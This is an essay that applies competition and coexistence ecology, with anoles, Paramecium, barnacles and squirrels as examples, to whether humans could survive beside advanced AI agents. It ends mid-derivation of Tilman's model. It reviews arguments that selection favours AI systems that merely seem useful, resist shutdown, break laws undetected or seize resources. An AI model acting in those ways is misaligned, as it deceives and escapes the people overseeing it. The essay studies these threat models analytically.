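# How weaker species survive beside dominant ones, and whether humans could do the same among advanced AI agents

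## Competition, coexistence and what counts as survival

The green anole (*Anolis carolinensis*) is a small tree-climbing lizard, the only anole native to the southeastern United States. It now shares that region with the brown anole (*Anolis sagrei*), a species of the same genus (a congener) from Cuba that overlaps with it in diet and perching places. Stuart, Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid evolution of a native species following invasion by a congener*, followed the two species on small islands in Florida. In May 1995 they chose six islands with green anoles, released small groups of brown anoles on three and kept the other three as controls. By August the green anoles on the invaded islands were perching higher than those on the control islands, and the difference lasted until the measurements ended in 1998.

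When the team surveyed 30 islands in 2010, brown anoles had colonised all but five. Green anoles on six of the colonised islands had larger toepads, with more of the adhesive scales that help a lizard hold on to smooth, narrow branches, than green anoles on the five islands without brown anoles. That change took about 20 generations. The team also collected eggs from both kinds of island and raised the young in identical conditions. The difference in toepads remained, which suggests that it is inherited.

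*Herpetofaunal Community Change in Multiple Habitats after Fifteen Years* compared surveys of a southwest Florida preserve from 1995–97 and 2010–11 and reported that the green anole had apparently disappeared, possibly because of competition from the brown anole. But the surveys did not cover the treetops, where displaced green anoles would be.

AI agents are computer systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction, and future ones may surpass people at most of the work that people now rely on for their livelihoods and power. The question is whether humans could survive beside such agents in one of the ways that weaker species have survived beside dominant ones, or whether the agents would displace them.

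### Relations between species

Ecologists classify relations between two species by how each affects the other's survival and reproduction. A Macmillan textbook distinguishes five classes, each marked by a pair of signs for the effects on the two species, including the four described here. In mutualism (+/+), both species gain. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Species Interactions* gives the example of corals and the algae that live in them, where the algae supply the products of photosynthesis and take up nutrients in return. In commensalism (+/0), one species gains and the other feels little or no effect. In consumer–resource relations (+/−), which include predation, parasitism and grazing, one species gains at the other's expense, as when a lion eats an antelope. In competition (−/−), each species reduces what the other can get, as blue mussels and barnacles do on the shore between the tide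 lines.

Such lists often omit the remaining class, amensalism (−/0). An elephant crushes insects as it walks and neither gains nor loses by it. Amensalism belongs on the list because a stronger species can harm a weaker one without eating it, competing with it or benefiting from its absence.

The signs give the direction of an effect but not its size. Two species in a −/− relation may be almost evenly matched, or one may lose a few per cent of its numbers while the other dies out. Telling these cases apart requires a model and some terms to describe it.

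A lineage is a line of descent whose members pass on traits. A species is a lineage, and so is a family of AI systems that arise as modified copies of earlier ones. Whether AI systems evolve in the Darwinian sense is a separate question. Fitness is the number of descendants, or copies, that a type leaves compared with its rivals. A niche is the conditions and resources that a species needs and uses, which for a green anole include perches and insects. A dominant competitor is a species that would drive another out if both depended on exactly the same resources.

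### The competition equations

Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka worked out the standard model of competition in the 1920s and early 1930s. For two species it has one equation each:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − α₁₁N₁ − α₁₂N₂)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − α₂₁N₁ − α₂₂N₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of the two species, t is time, and dN₁/dt is the rate at which the first species' numbers change. The growth rate r₁ is how fast species 1 multiplies, per individual, when both species are rare. The four α terms are competition coefficients, which measure how much one additional individual slows a species' growth. The first subscript is the species affected and the second is the species causing the effect. For example, α₁₁ is the effect of species 1 on itself, through crowding and shared food, and α₁₂ is the effect of species 2 on species 1. If species 2 is absent, species 1 grows until α₁₁N₁ equals 1, so its numbers settle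 at 1/α₁₁, its carrying capacity.

These equations describe only numbers that grow and limits that stop them, not genes or bodies, so they can be applied outside biology. Their application to AI is loose, though, because it is unclear what should count as one individual when a developer can run thousands of copies of one system and switch them off again.

Whether the weaker species lasts depends on how it does once it is rare, because bad years push every population down sooner or later. The test is to give the rival the whole habitat and then add a few individuals of the other species. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* set out the derivation in two steps. With species 1 absent, species 2 settles at its carrying capacity, 1/α₂₂. Now introduce species 1 in numbers so small that N₁ is practically zero. Putting N₂ = 1/α₂₂ into the first equation gives the growth rate of each newcomer:

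r₁(1 − α₁₂/α₂₂)

This is positive only if α₁₂ is smaller than α₂₂, meaning that members of species 2 hold back species 1 less than they hold back one another. By the same reasoning, species 2 can recover from rarity only if α₂₁ is smaller than α₁₁. When both conditions hold, each species rebounds whenever it becomes scarce, so the two coexist.

Suppose now that both species live on a single resource and use it in the same way. Each individual of species 1 removes an amount e₁ of the resource, and each individual of species 2 removes e₂. The species also differ in how much a given shortage slows their growth, with sensitivities s₁ and s₂. Every competition coefficient is then the sensitivity of the species being slowed times the consumption of the species slowing it, so α₁₂ = s₁e₂, α₂₂ = s₂e₂, and so on. The consumption terms cancel in the ratio α₁₂/α₂₂, so species 1 can recover from rarity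 only if s₁/s₂ is below 1. By the same reasoning, species 2 can recover only if s₂/s₁ is below 1, and both cannot be true. Unless the sensitivities are exactly equal, the species that can still grow when the resource is too scarce for its rival will take over. A 1% advantage is enough, though the takeover is slower than with a 50% advantage.

Ecologists call this loss competitive exclusion, or Gause's principle, after the biologist who tested it on microbes in the laboratory. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (Johnson and Hastings, 2022) gives the general form of the principle, which is that no more than L species can coexist by dividing up L resources.

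Two species that share a resource may use different parts of it, which can allow them to coexist. Girel and Richard (2026), in *Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource*, analysed two consumers of one resource whose units age, as when one predator takes young prey and another takes adults. They proved that the two can coexist stably under certain conditions, one of which is that their consumption rates across the ages of the prey are not proportional to each other.

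### Chesson's rule

Most pairs of species lie between complete overlap and none. The ecologist Peter Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, deals with these cases by splitting the competition coefficients into two quantities, niche overlap (written ρ) and a fitness ratio (written κ₁/κ₂). For the equations above they are:

ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁ / α₁₁α₂₂)

κ₁/κ₂ = √(α₂₁α₂₂ / α₁₁α₁₂)

Overlap compares the harm that the species do to each other with the harm that each does to itself. It runs from 0, where they do not affect each other at all, to 1, where they use the same resources in the same proportions. The fitness ratio compares their overall competitive strength. Multiplying out the definitions shows that α₁₂/α₂₂ equals ρ × κ₂/κ₁, so the condition for species 1 to recover from rarity becomes κ₁/κ₂ > ρ. The condition for species 2 becomes κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ. Put together, they make Chesson's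 rule for coexistence:

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

Two species have an overlap of 0.5 if, for example, they live on two foods of equal value and supply, and each eats its preferred food about 3.7 times as fast as the other food. Under the rule, they can then coexist if their fitness ratio is between 0.5 and 2, so a rival more than twice as fit excludes the weaker species. The table shows how the weaker species fares as its rival grows stronger, assuming either species alone would settle at 1,000 individuals.

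| Rival's fitness, as a multiple of the weaker species' | Weaker species' growth when rare, as a share of r₁ | Weaker species' final number | Rival's final number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +50% | 667 | 667 |
| 1.5 | +25% | 333 | 889 |
| 1.9 | +5% | 67 | 982 |
| 2.5 | −25% | 0 | 1,000 |

The less two species overlap, the larger the advantage one needs to exclude the other. At an overlap of 2/3, Chesson's own example, a 1.5-fold advantage is enough, while at 0.1 it takes a tenfold one. If the overlap is zero, no advantage is large enough. Even equally strong species cannot coexist indefinitely when their overlap is complete, because neither tends to recover from low numbers and their populations drift at random until one dies out. Chesson's earlier review, *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000), treats this as unstable coexistence, in which diversity slowly decays.

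In the model from which Chesson derives κ, a species' strength is the most it could harvest from untouched resources minus the intake an individual needs to replace itself, all divided by how sensitive the species' growth is to shortage. A species can therefore fall behind because it gathers less or because it needs more to replace itself. Outside pressure can also change the ratio of strengths between species. If a predator kills mainly the dominant species, that species needs more food to replace its losses, so its κ falls, and a weaker species that was dying out may be able to stay.

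Experimenters have applied the rule to pairs of living species. *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species* tested two small flowering plants, *Plectritis congesta* and *Valerianella locusta*, in wet and dry soil. The native *Plectritis* could increase from rarity in established stands of *Valerianella* in both soils, so here the introduced species was the weaker one. *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* paired strains of baker's yeast with strains of a bacterium and measured how fast the weaker of each pair could invade. Differences in fitness accounted for 48% of the variation in that speed, and differences in niche for 8.5%. This is evidence that the size of the rival's advantage matters a good deal. However, the experimenters estimated fitness from the population each strain reached when grown alone, a rough measure,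 and the result concerns only one yeast and one bacterium.

### How far the theory reaches

Johnson and Hastings note that the rule works only for two species and only in models that resemble the Lotka–Volterra equations. No simple inequality replaces it for three or more species, so it would not describe a world in which humans faced many rival AI lineages at once. Johnson and Hastings also object to the word "fitness", since κ is a ratio of competitive effects and does not count offspring. Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, prefer "competitive advantage" and complain that ecologists have often used the split between niche and fitness differences too simply, for instance to claim that arbitrarily similar species can coexist stably.

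Recovery from rarity is an imperfect test of coexistence. Some species breed poorly when scarce, so they may persist beside a rival at high numbers but fail to recover after a collapse. Conversely, a newcomer may increase at first and then die out because its arrival shifts the established species into a state that excludes it. Small populations can also die out by chance even when their predicted growth rate is positive.

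The test's most important assumption for the comparison with AI is that the surroundings settle into a steady pattern. Johnson and Hastings accept the test where conditions change much more slowly than populations do, as when the climate warms over decades while algae in a lake complete an invasion within a few years. A human generation takes about 25 years, but AI developers change their systems within months. A fitness ratio well inside Chesson's range today could therefore fall outside it before the human population had responded.

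Other ecologists think the whole approach puts too much emphasis on exclusion. In 1961 G. E. Hutchinson asked how dozens of species of floating algae could live in one well-mixed lake with only a handful of limiting nutrients. Later theorists answered that when conditions vary, species can specialise in different phases of the variation, and in theory any number can coexist this way. Simha and colleagues (2022) argue that the exclusion principle has led researchers to look for what drives species out, when they need to explain why so many live together. This is a fair criticism of where ecologists have looked, but the mathematics still holds. Exclusion follows whenever its conditions are met, though the abundance of species in nature suggests that they are seldom met exactly. Knowing that one side is more capable is therefore not enough to predict that the other will disappear. We also need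 to know how much the stronger side uses up of what the weaker side needs.

### Four meanings of survival

The species in the third row of the table, with 67 individuals where it could have had 1,000, has survived in one sense and fared badly in another. The word can mean at least four things:

- The lineage continues: some members remain and go on reproducing.
- Its numbers hold, at or near the level they would have without the rival.
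- It keeps control of its own reproduction, so that no other lineage decides which of its members breed, how often, or with whom.
- Its members live well.

The equations cover only the first two senses. They track the number of individuals, not who controls their breeding or what their lives are like, so even a secure result about coexistence leaves the last two open. In practice, a species can also survive in one sense and not in another. Chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth, but people decide which of them breed and how nearly all of them live. If humanity shrank to a few million people who governed themselves and lived in comfort, it would have lost most of its numbers but kept everything else. Someone who predicts that humanity will survive beside AI agents may mean any of the four, and an argument for the first may not support the third.

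For any route by which a weaker lineage might last, four questions bring out how much the route is worth:

1. What does the stronger side gain or lose from the weaker side's presence? Where it gains, its own success helps to sustain the weaker side. Where it loses, each increase in its power makes the weaker side's position worse.
2. How far do the two depend on the same resources? This is the overlap in Chesson's rule, and it sets how large an advantage the weaker side can withstand.
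3. Who controls the weaker side's reproduction?
4. What does the weaker side give up in order to stay?

The answers to these questions are fairly favorable for the green anoles on the Florida islands. The green anoles probably harm the brown anoles somewhat, since the two species use similar perches and overlap in diet, but moving up the trees reduced that overlap. Nobody has reported a successful cross between the species, and the green anoles choose their own mates. However, they lost the lower part of their habitat, while green anoles living without a competitor move freely between the ground and the crowns of the trees.

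## The case that dominant competitors displace weaker ones

The green anoles survived on the Florida islands because they could still live in the upper parts of the trees. People who expect advanced AI to displace humans doubt that humans would have any such refuge. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection will act on AI systems, that these systems will surpass humans in every ability, and that selection will favour the ones that serve themselves.

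### Hendrycks's argument

Natural selection does not require genes. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, it operates in any population where individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions. Companies, armies and private users want different systems for different work, which produces variety. Developers build new systems by modifying old ones, and even when they train a system from scratch they reuse designs and data that worked before. Customers adopt some systems more widely than others, and rival firms imitate the successful ones.

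Hendrycks also relies on the Price equation, which gives the change in the average of a trait from one generation to the next. If z is the trait, w is the number of copies that an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average, then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Cov(w, z) is the covariance between copying and the trait. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and zero if all individuals have the same amount or if the trait makes no difference to copying. The other term is zero when copying is exact, because Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its copies.

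Suppose one AI agent in ten will break the law when it can expect to get away with it, and the others never will. If users make 20% more copies of each lawbreaker than of each other agent because lawbreakers get more done, the lawbreakers' share rises from 10% to 11.8% after one round of copying, to about half after 12 rounds and to 90% after 24. Hendrycks contrasts these two kinds of agent, but the numbers here are only illustrative.

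Hendrycks's case that AI systems will surpass humans rests largely on hardware and copying. Microprocessors run at least a million times faster than neurons, and a mind that thought a million times faster than a person would have about 11 days for each of the person's seconds. An AI system can also copy itself exactly, whereas people need nine months and about 20 years to produce a working adult. The speed comparison is weak evidence, since a computer may need an enormous number of operations for each step of thought. The copying advantage is stronger evidence because it holds even for systems no cleverer than people. Hendrycks also considers whether AI systems might include humans in their decisions because varied groups often judge better than single experts. He replies that the gap in ability would be too large for this to work, as it would be on a jury of adults and toddlers.

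Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads an individual's own kind at the expense of others, whether or not it is intended. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, because their mother becomes ready to mate sooner and the killer fathers more cubs of his own. The AI systems that spread could include ones that only seem useful, ones that are hard to switch off because much else depends on them, and ones that gather money and influence. A careful developer could try to build systems without these traits but might lose customers to a less careful one, and armies face similar pressure from their rivals. Hendrycks does not expect reciprocity to help, since systems far more capable than people would gain little from cooperating with them.

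He cites the position of humans among other animals as a precedent. People are physically weaker than tigers and gorillas, yet he writes that the survival of both now "depends entirely upon us". Wild tigers still feed themselves and choose their own mates, but they depend on human restraint. People could exterminate them without becoming better than tigers at hunting deer.

*The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, disputes that selection by far-sighted developers would favour selfish traits, though it accepts that AI systems reproducing without supervision could gravely endanger human societies. Even if Hendrycks is right about selection, his argument shows only that selfish AI systems would replace unselfish ones, because this kind of selection compares AI systems with one another. It would take a further step to show that they would displace humans. Cuckoos, for example, are selfish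 in his sense and ruin the broods of the birds that raise their young, but they do not affect the rabbits in the same field.

### The claim about shared resources

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels discuss AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans set the selection criteria and control copying, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from open environments and human control erodes. They argue that in the ecosystem scenario, selfish copying reliably produces cheating, parasitism and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

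*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, connects this to human survival. AI systems and people use some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator "will sooner or later divert resources that are vital to our survival". According to the statement, this does not require superior intelligence, since the rabies virus has no intelligence yet manipulates the behaviour of the mammals it infects. The argument therefore does not depend on Hendrycks being right about how capable AI systems will become.

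A rival that shares a resource with people will drive them out, however, only if it also becomes numerous enough. In the competition equations, α₁₂N₂, the harm each rival does times the number of rivals, must exceed 1. Two populations can share a vital resource without reaching that point if something else limits the stronger one. Bacteria, grasses and rats all replicate efficiently and share resources with people, but predators, diseases and shortages of other things have so far kept each of them from taking everything.

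The reply is that AI systems would arrive without such limits, because they would have no natural predators and no established diseases except the software that people wrote to attack them. Rainey (2023) compares self-replicating AI systems to viruses and other invasive organisms, and warns that they could spread uncontrollably, deplete the Earth's resources and disrupt ecosystems. If that comparison is right, the history of species that entered new territory offers a test of the warning.

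### When humans arrived

Roughly two-thirds of the genera of large land mammals (over about 44 kg) died out between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as modern humans spread to new continents. The losses were heaviest in Australia and the Americas, where modern humans were newcomers, and lightest in Africa, where large animals had lived beside humans and their ancestors for millions of years. Researchers still dispute how many of these extinctions people caused. In North America, many of them coincided with the spread of hunters and with abrupt climate changes at the end of the last ice age.

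New Zealand is a clearer case because people reached it late. Polynesians settled there in the 13th century and found nine species of moa, which were large flightless birds. The tallest could reach leaves more than three metres up. All nine species were extinct within about two centuries, and no change in climate was large enough to explain the loss. The settlers ate the birds and their eggs and burned large areas of forest.

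Neither hunting nor burning is competition in the sense of the equations, since the settlers did not live on the moa's food. Hunting can exterminate a species even if hunters kill only a small share of it each year. If a large mammal's numbers can grow by 5% a year at best, hunters who kill 6% a year will reduce 100,000 animals to the last one in a little over 1,000 years. A predator that eats only one kind of prey dwindles as the prey becomes scarce, which gives the survivors a chance to recover. Human hunters could live on fish, small game and plants, so the decline of large animals did little to reduce the number of hunters.

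Neanderthals are a better test of competition because they hunted the same herds as modern humans, lived in many of the same places and made comparable tools. Modern humans had reached Europe by about 45,000 years ago, and Neanderthals had disappeared as a distinct population by about 40,000 years ago. The timing suggests that modern humans were responsible, but Neanderthals were already few and scattered, and they also faced sharp swings in climate. Computer models suggest that inbreeding and chance alone could have ended populations that small. Modern humans may have driven Neanderthals out by gathering food more efficiently, or they may have finished off a population that was already failing. There is not yet enough evidence to tell which.

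Neanderthals and modern humans also interbred, and people whose ancestors lived outside Africa carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA. Part of the Neanderthal lineage therefore survives in the weak sense that some of its genes are still passed on, but for some 40,000 years there have been no Neanderthals living as a group or making their own decisions.

### Red and grey squirrels

Landowners began releasing North American grey squirrels in Britain in the 1870s. The greys have since replaced the native red squirrel across most of England and Wales, and most of Britain's remaining reds live in Scotland. Greys digest acorns better than reds do and reach higher densities in broadleaved woods. Where greys are numerous, fewer young reds survive to breed.

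But disease also helps grey squirrels replace reds. Greys carry squirrelpox, a virus that does them little harm and kills most of the red squirrels that catch it. Reds have disappeared much faster where the local greys carried the virus. In northern Italy greys have replaced reds without a squirrelpox outbreak, so competition can be enough on its own, though it takes longer.

Red squirrels have lasted best in conifer forests, where greys have less of an advantage, and in places with pine martens, which catch greys more readily than reds. In terms of Chesson's rule, the marten lowers the greys' competitive strength. A prediction based only on how well each species gathers food would have underestimated how fast the reds would decline, because it left out the virus. Leaving out the marten would also have made it too pessimistic about the reds in parts of Ireland and Scotland.

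### What introduced species have done

Single cases can support either side, so ecologists have counted extinctions by cause. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (2020) reports that introduced species contributed to 261 of 782 recorded animal extinctions and 39 of 153 plant extinctions. They were the most frequent cause in both groups, ahead of hunting, harvesting and agriculture. Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi (2019) gives the same shares, 33% for animals and 25% for plants, because both papers rest on the same work. Native species contributed to fewer than 3% of the animal extinctions and 5% of the plant extinctions, and other causes were more often involved in those cases than in extinctions linked to introduced species.

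The contrast between native and introduced species supports the worry about newcomers. Among species that have lived together for a long time, those likely to be driven out already have been, and the survivors have had time to adapt to one another. Humans have no such history with AI systems. The species most vulnerable to newcomers are said to be those that live on a single island, with little experience of mammalian predators or herbivores and nowhere to escape to. Humanity as a whole is in a similar position, since it has no second planet from which to recover.

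The totals are much weaker evidence about competition, because they include every kind of harm a newcomer can do and count extinctions in which an introduced species was only one of several causes. According to the warning, introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to cause extinctions. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions at the Species and Subspecies Level* (2012) identifies predation on adults, eggs and chicks as the most important mechanism among birds. Rats and cats did most of the damage, along with the brown tree snake on Guam.

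The ecologist Mark Davis reached a similar conclusion in 2003. He found many extinctions caused by introduced predators and diseases, especially on islands and in lakes, but surprisingly few that could be attributed to competition from introduced species. In *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions* (2004), Gurevitch and Padilla questioned whether introduced species were generally responsible for widespread extinctions and called for a more critical look at the data. An introduced grass may dominate a damaged meadow because it drove out the native plants, or because ploughing had already removed them.

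Island plants give the strongest evidence that competition alone seldom causes extinction. Dov Sax and Steven Gaines reported in 2008 that oceanic islands now had about as many introduced plant species as native ones, but that competition from the introduced plants had caused few extinctions. New Zealand has roughly 2,000 native plant species and a similar number of introduced ones growing wild, yet it has lost only a handful of the natives. If introduced plants usually excluded the ones they competed with, so few extinctions would be very hard to explain.

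Sax and Gaines also raised the main objection to this reading, which is that the extinctions may still be coming. Ecologists speak of an extinction debt when a species is still present but conditions already doom it. Suppose a native plant could increase by 10% a year in an empty habitat, but a rival has filled the habitat and the native's growth rate when rare is now −25% of that, as for the weakest species in the previous section's table. It would then decline by 2.5% a year, and the equations show that a remnant of one million plants would last about 550 years. At −5%, it would last about 2,800 years. The standard lists of extinctions go back only to 1500, and many introductions are much more recent, so we cannot tell from a count of extinctions so far whether a surviving plant will persist or is slowly dying out.

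Global extinction is also a late sign of trouble. Ricciardi (2004), replying to Gurevitch and Padilla, pointed out that a species typically has hundreds of genetically distinct populations and can lose many of them without counting as extinct. The red squirrel, for example, has lost most of its English populations but remains common across much of Europe and Asia. Humans could likewise disappear from half the countries where they now live without being extinct.

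These objections weaken the claim that competition is harmless, but they do not show that it usually drives species extinct. Some native plants on islands will probably die out in the coming centuries, though nobody knows how many. The evidence so far suggests that competitors eliminate species more slowly and less reliably than predators, diseases and animals that destroy vegetation.

### Why a list of survivors misleads

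A book on coexistence could make survival beside a stronger species look normal, because it would mostly list the lineages that lasted and omit those that died out. This error is called survivorship bias. Suppose there are 1,000 encounters between a stronger and a weaker species. In 900 of them the weaker species dies out within 300 years, and in the other 100 the two coexist. A naturalist who arrives after 500 years finds only the 100 surviving pairs. Judging from those pairs, she would put the weaker species' chance of survival at 100%, when it was 10%.

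Lists of extinctions leave out the encounters that did no harm, because they include only species that died out. Introduced species contributed to a third of animal extinctions, but this figure doesn't measure how often an introduced species exterminates another. In New Zealand, very few native plants have been lost since some 2,000 foreign plants were introduced, while a handful of introduced mammals, including rats and stoats, have helped exterminate many native birds. Species that arrived but failed to establish themselves are even rarer in the records, because often nobody noticed them.

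A fair estimate of how often stronger species displace weaker ones would have to include every encounter, whatever its outcome. Researchers would need a measure of strength that does not depend on who won, since otherwise "the stronger species usually wins" is true by definition. They would also have to follow each pair from first contact for the same number of the weaker species' generations, and record separately whether the weaker lineage survived, kept its numbers and controlled its own reproduction. Cases that share a cause, such as rats reaching 50 islands on the ships of one trading network, would need less weight because they are not independent tests.

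Large mammals come closest to such a list, because bones preserve a record of the losers. Of the genera alive before humans spread, about one in three survived. That rate reflects the effects of climate as well as people, and it mostly concerns animals that people hunted. None of these animals had created the humans who arrived or could decide how many to let in. The rate can be a starting point for estimating how humans would fare among advanced AI agents, but these differences could move the estimate a long way in either direction.

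The philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thought it further off than they did. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three argue that governments should not wait for better estimates. They say policy should be based on the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion, which includes the possible collapse of human society. This argument supports caution under uncertainty, but does not show how often weaker lineages lose.

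### A rival or a change of habitat

The cases differ in how the stronger species affected the weaker one's surroundings. A species that competes for one resource also suffers from the shortage it causes, so its numbers stop rising as the shortage deepens. The weaker species can often switch to something its rival uses less, as the anoles did when they moved up the trees. A species that remakes the habitat may not be harmed by the change, so it can keep growing while the weaker species loses both its preferred resource and its alternatives.

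A dominant species can harm a weaker one without competing with it. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* describes how introduced pigs in Hawaii alter the vegetation by foraging, which allows mosquitoes carrying bird malaria and pox to spread. If the birds have no effect on the pigs, α₂₁ is zero, and so is the niche overlap in Chesson's rule. Zero overlap would normally make the weaker species safe, but here the fitness ratio is also zero, so the rule gives no protection. The basic test still applies, and the birds die out if α₁₂ exceeds α₂₂, meaning that each additional pig slows the birds' growth more than it slows the growth of other pigs.

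That ratio also determines how fast the weaker population disappears. Human populations have grown at about 3% a year at their fastest. With that growth rate in the equations, and ignoring crowding among people, a human population of eight billion would take about 3,000 years to disappear if an AI lineage harmed people 1.25 times as much as it harmed itself. At a ratio of 20, it would take about 40 years. A rival for the same resource will seldom reach a ratio that high, because whatever it takes from others it also takes from itself. A lineage that needs electricity and metals, but not farmland, drinkable water or a mild climate, could easily reach it.

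The biological record therefore partly supports Hendrycks. It supports his view that greater ability can bring power over other species, and it shows newcomers exterminating species that had no defence against them, but it does not support the idea that being outdone is usually fatal. An AI system that did all office work better and more cheaply than people would be a formidable rival for one source of income, but people could survive that if they had other ways to get food and shelter, or a share in what the system produced. AI systems that expanded without limit and converted land, water and energy to their own use would be more dangerous, because people would have no equivalent of the treetops to move to.

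## Survival by using different resources

On the Florida islands, green anoles moved to higher perches, where they overlapped less with their rival. Ecologists call this niche partitioning, meaning that competitors coexist because they differ in what they use, or in where or when they use it. The best evidence comes from experiments in which biologists kept two competitors together, or removed one, and recorded what happened to the other.

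### Gause's cultures

In *The Struggle for Existence*, the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause described growing competing species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria. He put 20 cells of *Paramecium aurelia* and 20 of the larger *Paramecium caudatum* into a tube with five cubic centimetres of salt solution and a fixed dose of bacteria, which could not multiply there. Each day he counted the cells in a tenth of the culture and discarded that portion. He then used a centrifuge to settle the remaining cells and replaced the liquid with fresh solution containing the same dose of bacteria, so the food supply was the same every day. He also grew each species alone for comparison.

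In the series with the least food, *P. aurelia* alone grew to a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* alone to 64, so a given volume of *P. caudatum* needed 1.64 times as much food. On the fifth day the mixed cultures held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. Together they needed as much food as 106 units of *P. aurelia*, so they were using the whole supply. From then on, either species could grow only at the other's expense. *P. caudatum* dwindled and disappeared, and Gause reported that one species always displaced the other completely.

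Gause's figures fit the theory closely. He assumed that each species' effect on the other was proportional to how much it ate, which gave 1.64 in one direction and 0.61 in the other. The product of the two is 1, so the overlap in Chesson's rule is also 1, and the species cannot coexist if one is even slightly stronger. In these tubes, the difference in strength came partly from the daily sampling. Each time Gause removed a tenth of the cells, he freed some food, and *P. aurelia*, which multiplied about 40% faster, took more than its share.

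Which species won depended on whether quick feeding or resistance to waste mattered more. The bacterium that Gause supplied as food gives off waste that slows the growth of *P. caudatum*. Without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia*, though *P. aurelia* still withstood waste better.

*P. caudatum* survived when Gause grew it with a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*. Macmillan's *Resource partitioning allows species to coexist despite overlapping use of limiting resources* gives the usual explanation, that *P. caudatum* ate bacteria floating in the liquid while *P. bursaria* ate yeast, which sinks. However, *Did Gause Have a Yeast Infection?* (Pritchard, Porter and Montagnes, 2016) found that neither *P. aurelia* nor *P. caudatum* can grow on yeast, and concluded that bacteria had contaminated Gause's yeast cultures. This makes it less certain that the two species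 divided the food as textbooks describe.

A later experiment points to a different resource. *P. bursaria* carries green algae inside its cell, which make sugars from sunlight. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* compared *P. bursaria* with and without its algae, growing each kind with each of two competitors that ate the same bacteria. *P. bursaria* with algae coexisted with both competitors, but when it had lost them, one species excluded the other. The algae apparently gave *P. bursaria* a source of food that its rivals could not use. Chemicals released in the *P. bursaria* cultures also seem to have affected the numbers of one competitor, so food may not be the whole explanation.

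In a later review, *The Principles of Biocoenology*, Gause suggested that the number of niches limits how many species a habitat can hold, and that this is why more varied habitats hold more species. A seashore has many more niches than a well-stirred test tube of bacteria, which has one or perhaps two, but it is harder to tell on a seashore what keeps each species in its niche.

### Connell's barnacles

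Two barnacle species live on the rocky shores of Scotland. The smaller, *Chthamalus stellatus*, lives high on the shore, where the tide leaves it dry for long periods, and the acorn barnacle, *Semibalanus balanoides*, lives lower down. According to Macmillan's *Competition can affect species' distributions*, the larvae of both species settle between the tide lines, but the adults' zones barely overlap. This pattern alone doesn't show whether *Chthamalus* is unable to live lower down or whether something kills it there.

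In the 1950s, the ecologist Joseph Connell studied competition between *Chthamalus* and acorn barnacles at Millport on the Isle of Cumbrae. He mapped individual *Chthamalus* on patches of rock at different heights on the shore, and moved some stones carrying young *Chthamalus* to lower levels. On one half of each patch he removed the acorn barnacles that touched or surrounded a *Chthamalus*. He left the other half alone, then returned at intervals to see which animals had died.

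Where Connell had removed the acorn barnacles, *Chthamalus* survived well at nearly every height, including levels where adults are normally absent. Where he had left them, the acorn barnacles grew over *Chthamalus*, prised it off the rock or crushed it. The survivors were smaller, and small barnacles produce fewer young. Competition had therefore confined *Chthamalus* to the upper shore. A species' fundamental niche is the full range of conditions in which it could live, and its realised niche is the part it holds beside its competitors.

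The strength of this competition may vary from place to place. *Revisiting Connell* describes a similar experiment at Plymouth, in which researchers thinned out acorn barnacles and *Chthamalus montagui*, a close relative of Connell's species. They measured deaths and growth at two similar sites for eight weeks and found conflicting patterns. Eight weeks is a short time in a barnacle's life, so the result does not overturn Connell's, but it is a reason not to assume that every shore works like Millport's.

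### Places the stronger species cannot enter

*Chthamalus* keeps the upper shore because it can withstand drying out and acorn barnacles cannot. A refuge like this lasts only while conditions remain too harsh for the stronger species. In one experiment, ecologists built small roofs over rock high on a shore. Under an opaque roof, which kept off the sun, acorn barnacles survived the summer and grew over the *Chthamalus*. Under a transparent roof and on uncovered rock, the acorn barnacles died by the middle of summer and *Chthamalus* remained.

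Some refuges are places that the stronger species could enter but seldom does. African wild dogs hunt in packs and use twittering calls to stay together. Lions that overhear the calls can find the pack and steal its kills. The dogs therefore den where lions are unlikely to hear them. Macmillan notes that this means leaving habitat that would otherwise suit them, so the dogs, like the barnacles, give up territory for safety.

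### Weaker competitors that spread faster

A weaker species can also survive without any place of its own if it reaches newly emptied places first. The ecologist David Tilman modeled this in *Competition and biodiversity in spatially structured habitats* (1994). His model divides a habitat into many sites, each with room for one adult plant. Plants die at rate m, leaving their sites empty. The stronger competitor takes over any site its seeds reach, even if the weaker one already lives there, while the weaker competitor can settle only in empty sites.

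Let c₁ and c₂ be the rates at which the stronger and the weaker species send seeds to new sites. The stronger species spreads as if the other were not there, until it fills a share p₁ = 1 − m/c₁ of all sites. If the weaker species is rare, it gains sites at the rate c₂(1 − p₁) for each site it holds. It loses them to death at the rate m and to the stronger species at the rate c₁p₁. It can therefore increase only if

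c₂(1 − p₁) > m + c₁p₁

The right-hand side works out to exactly c₁, so the condition becomes

c₂/c₁ > 1/(1 − p₁)

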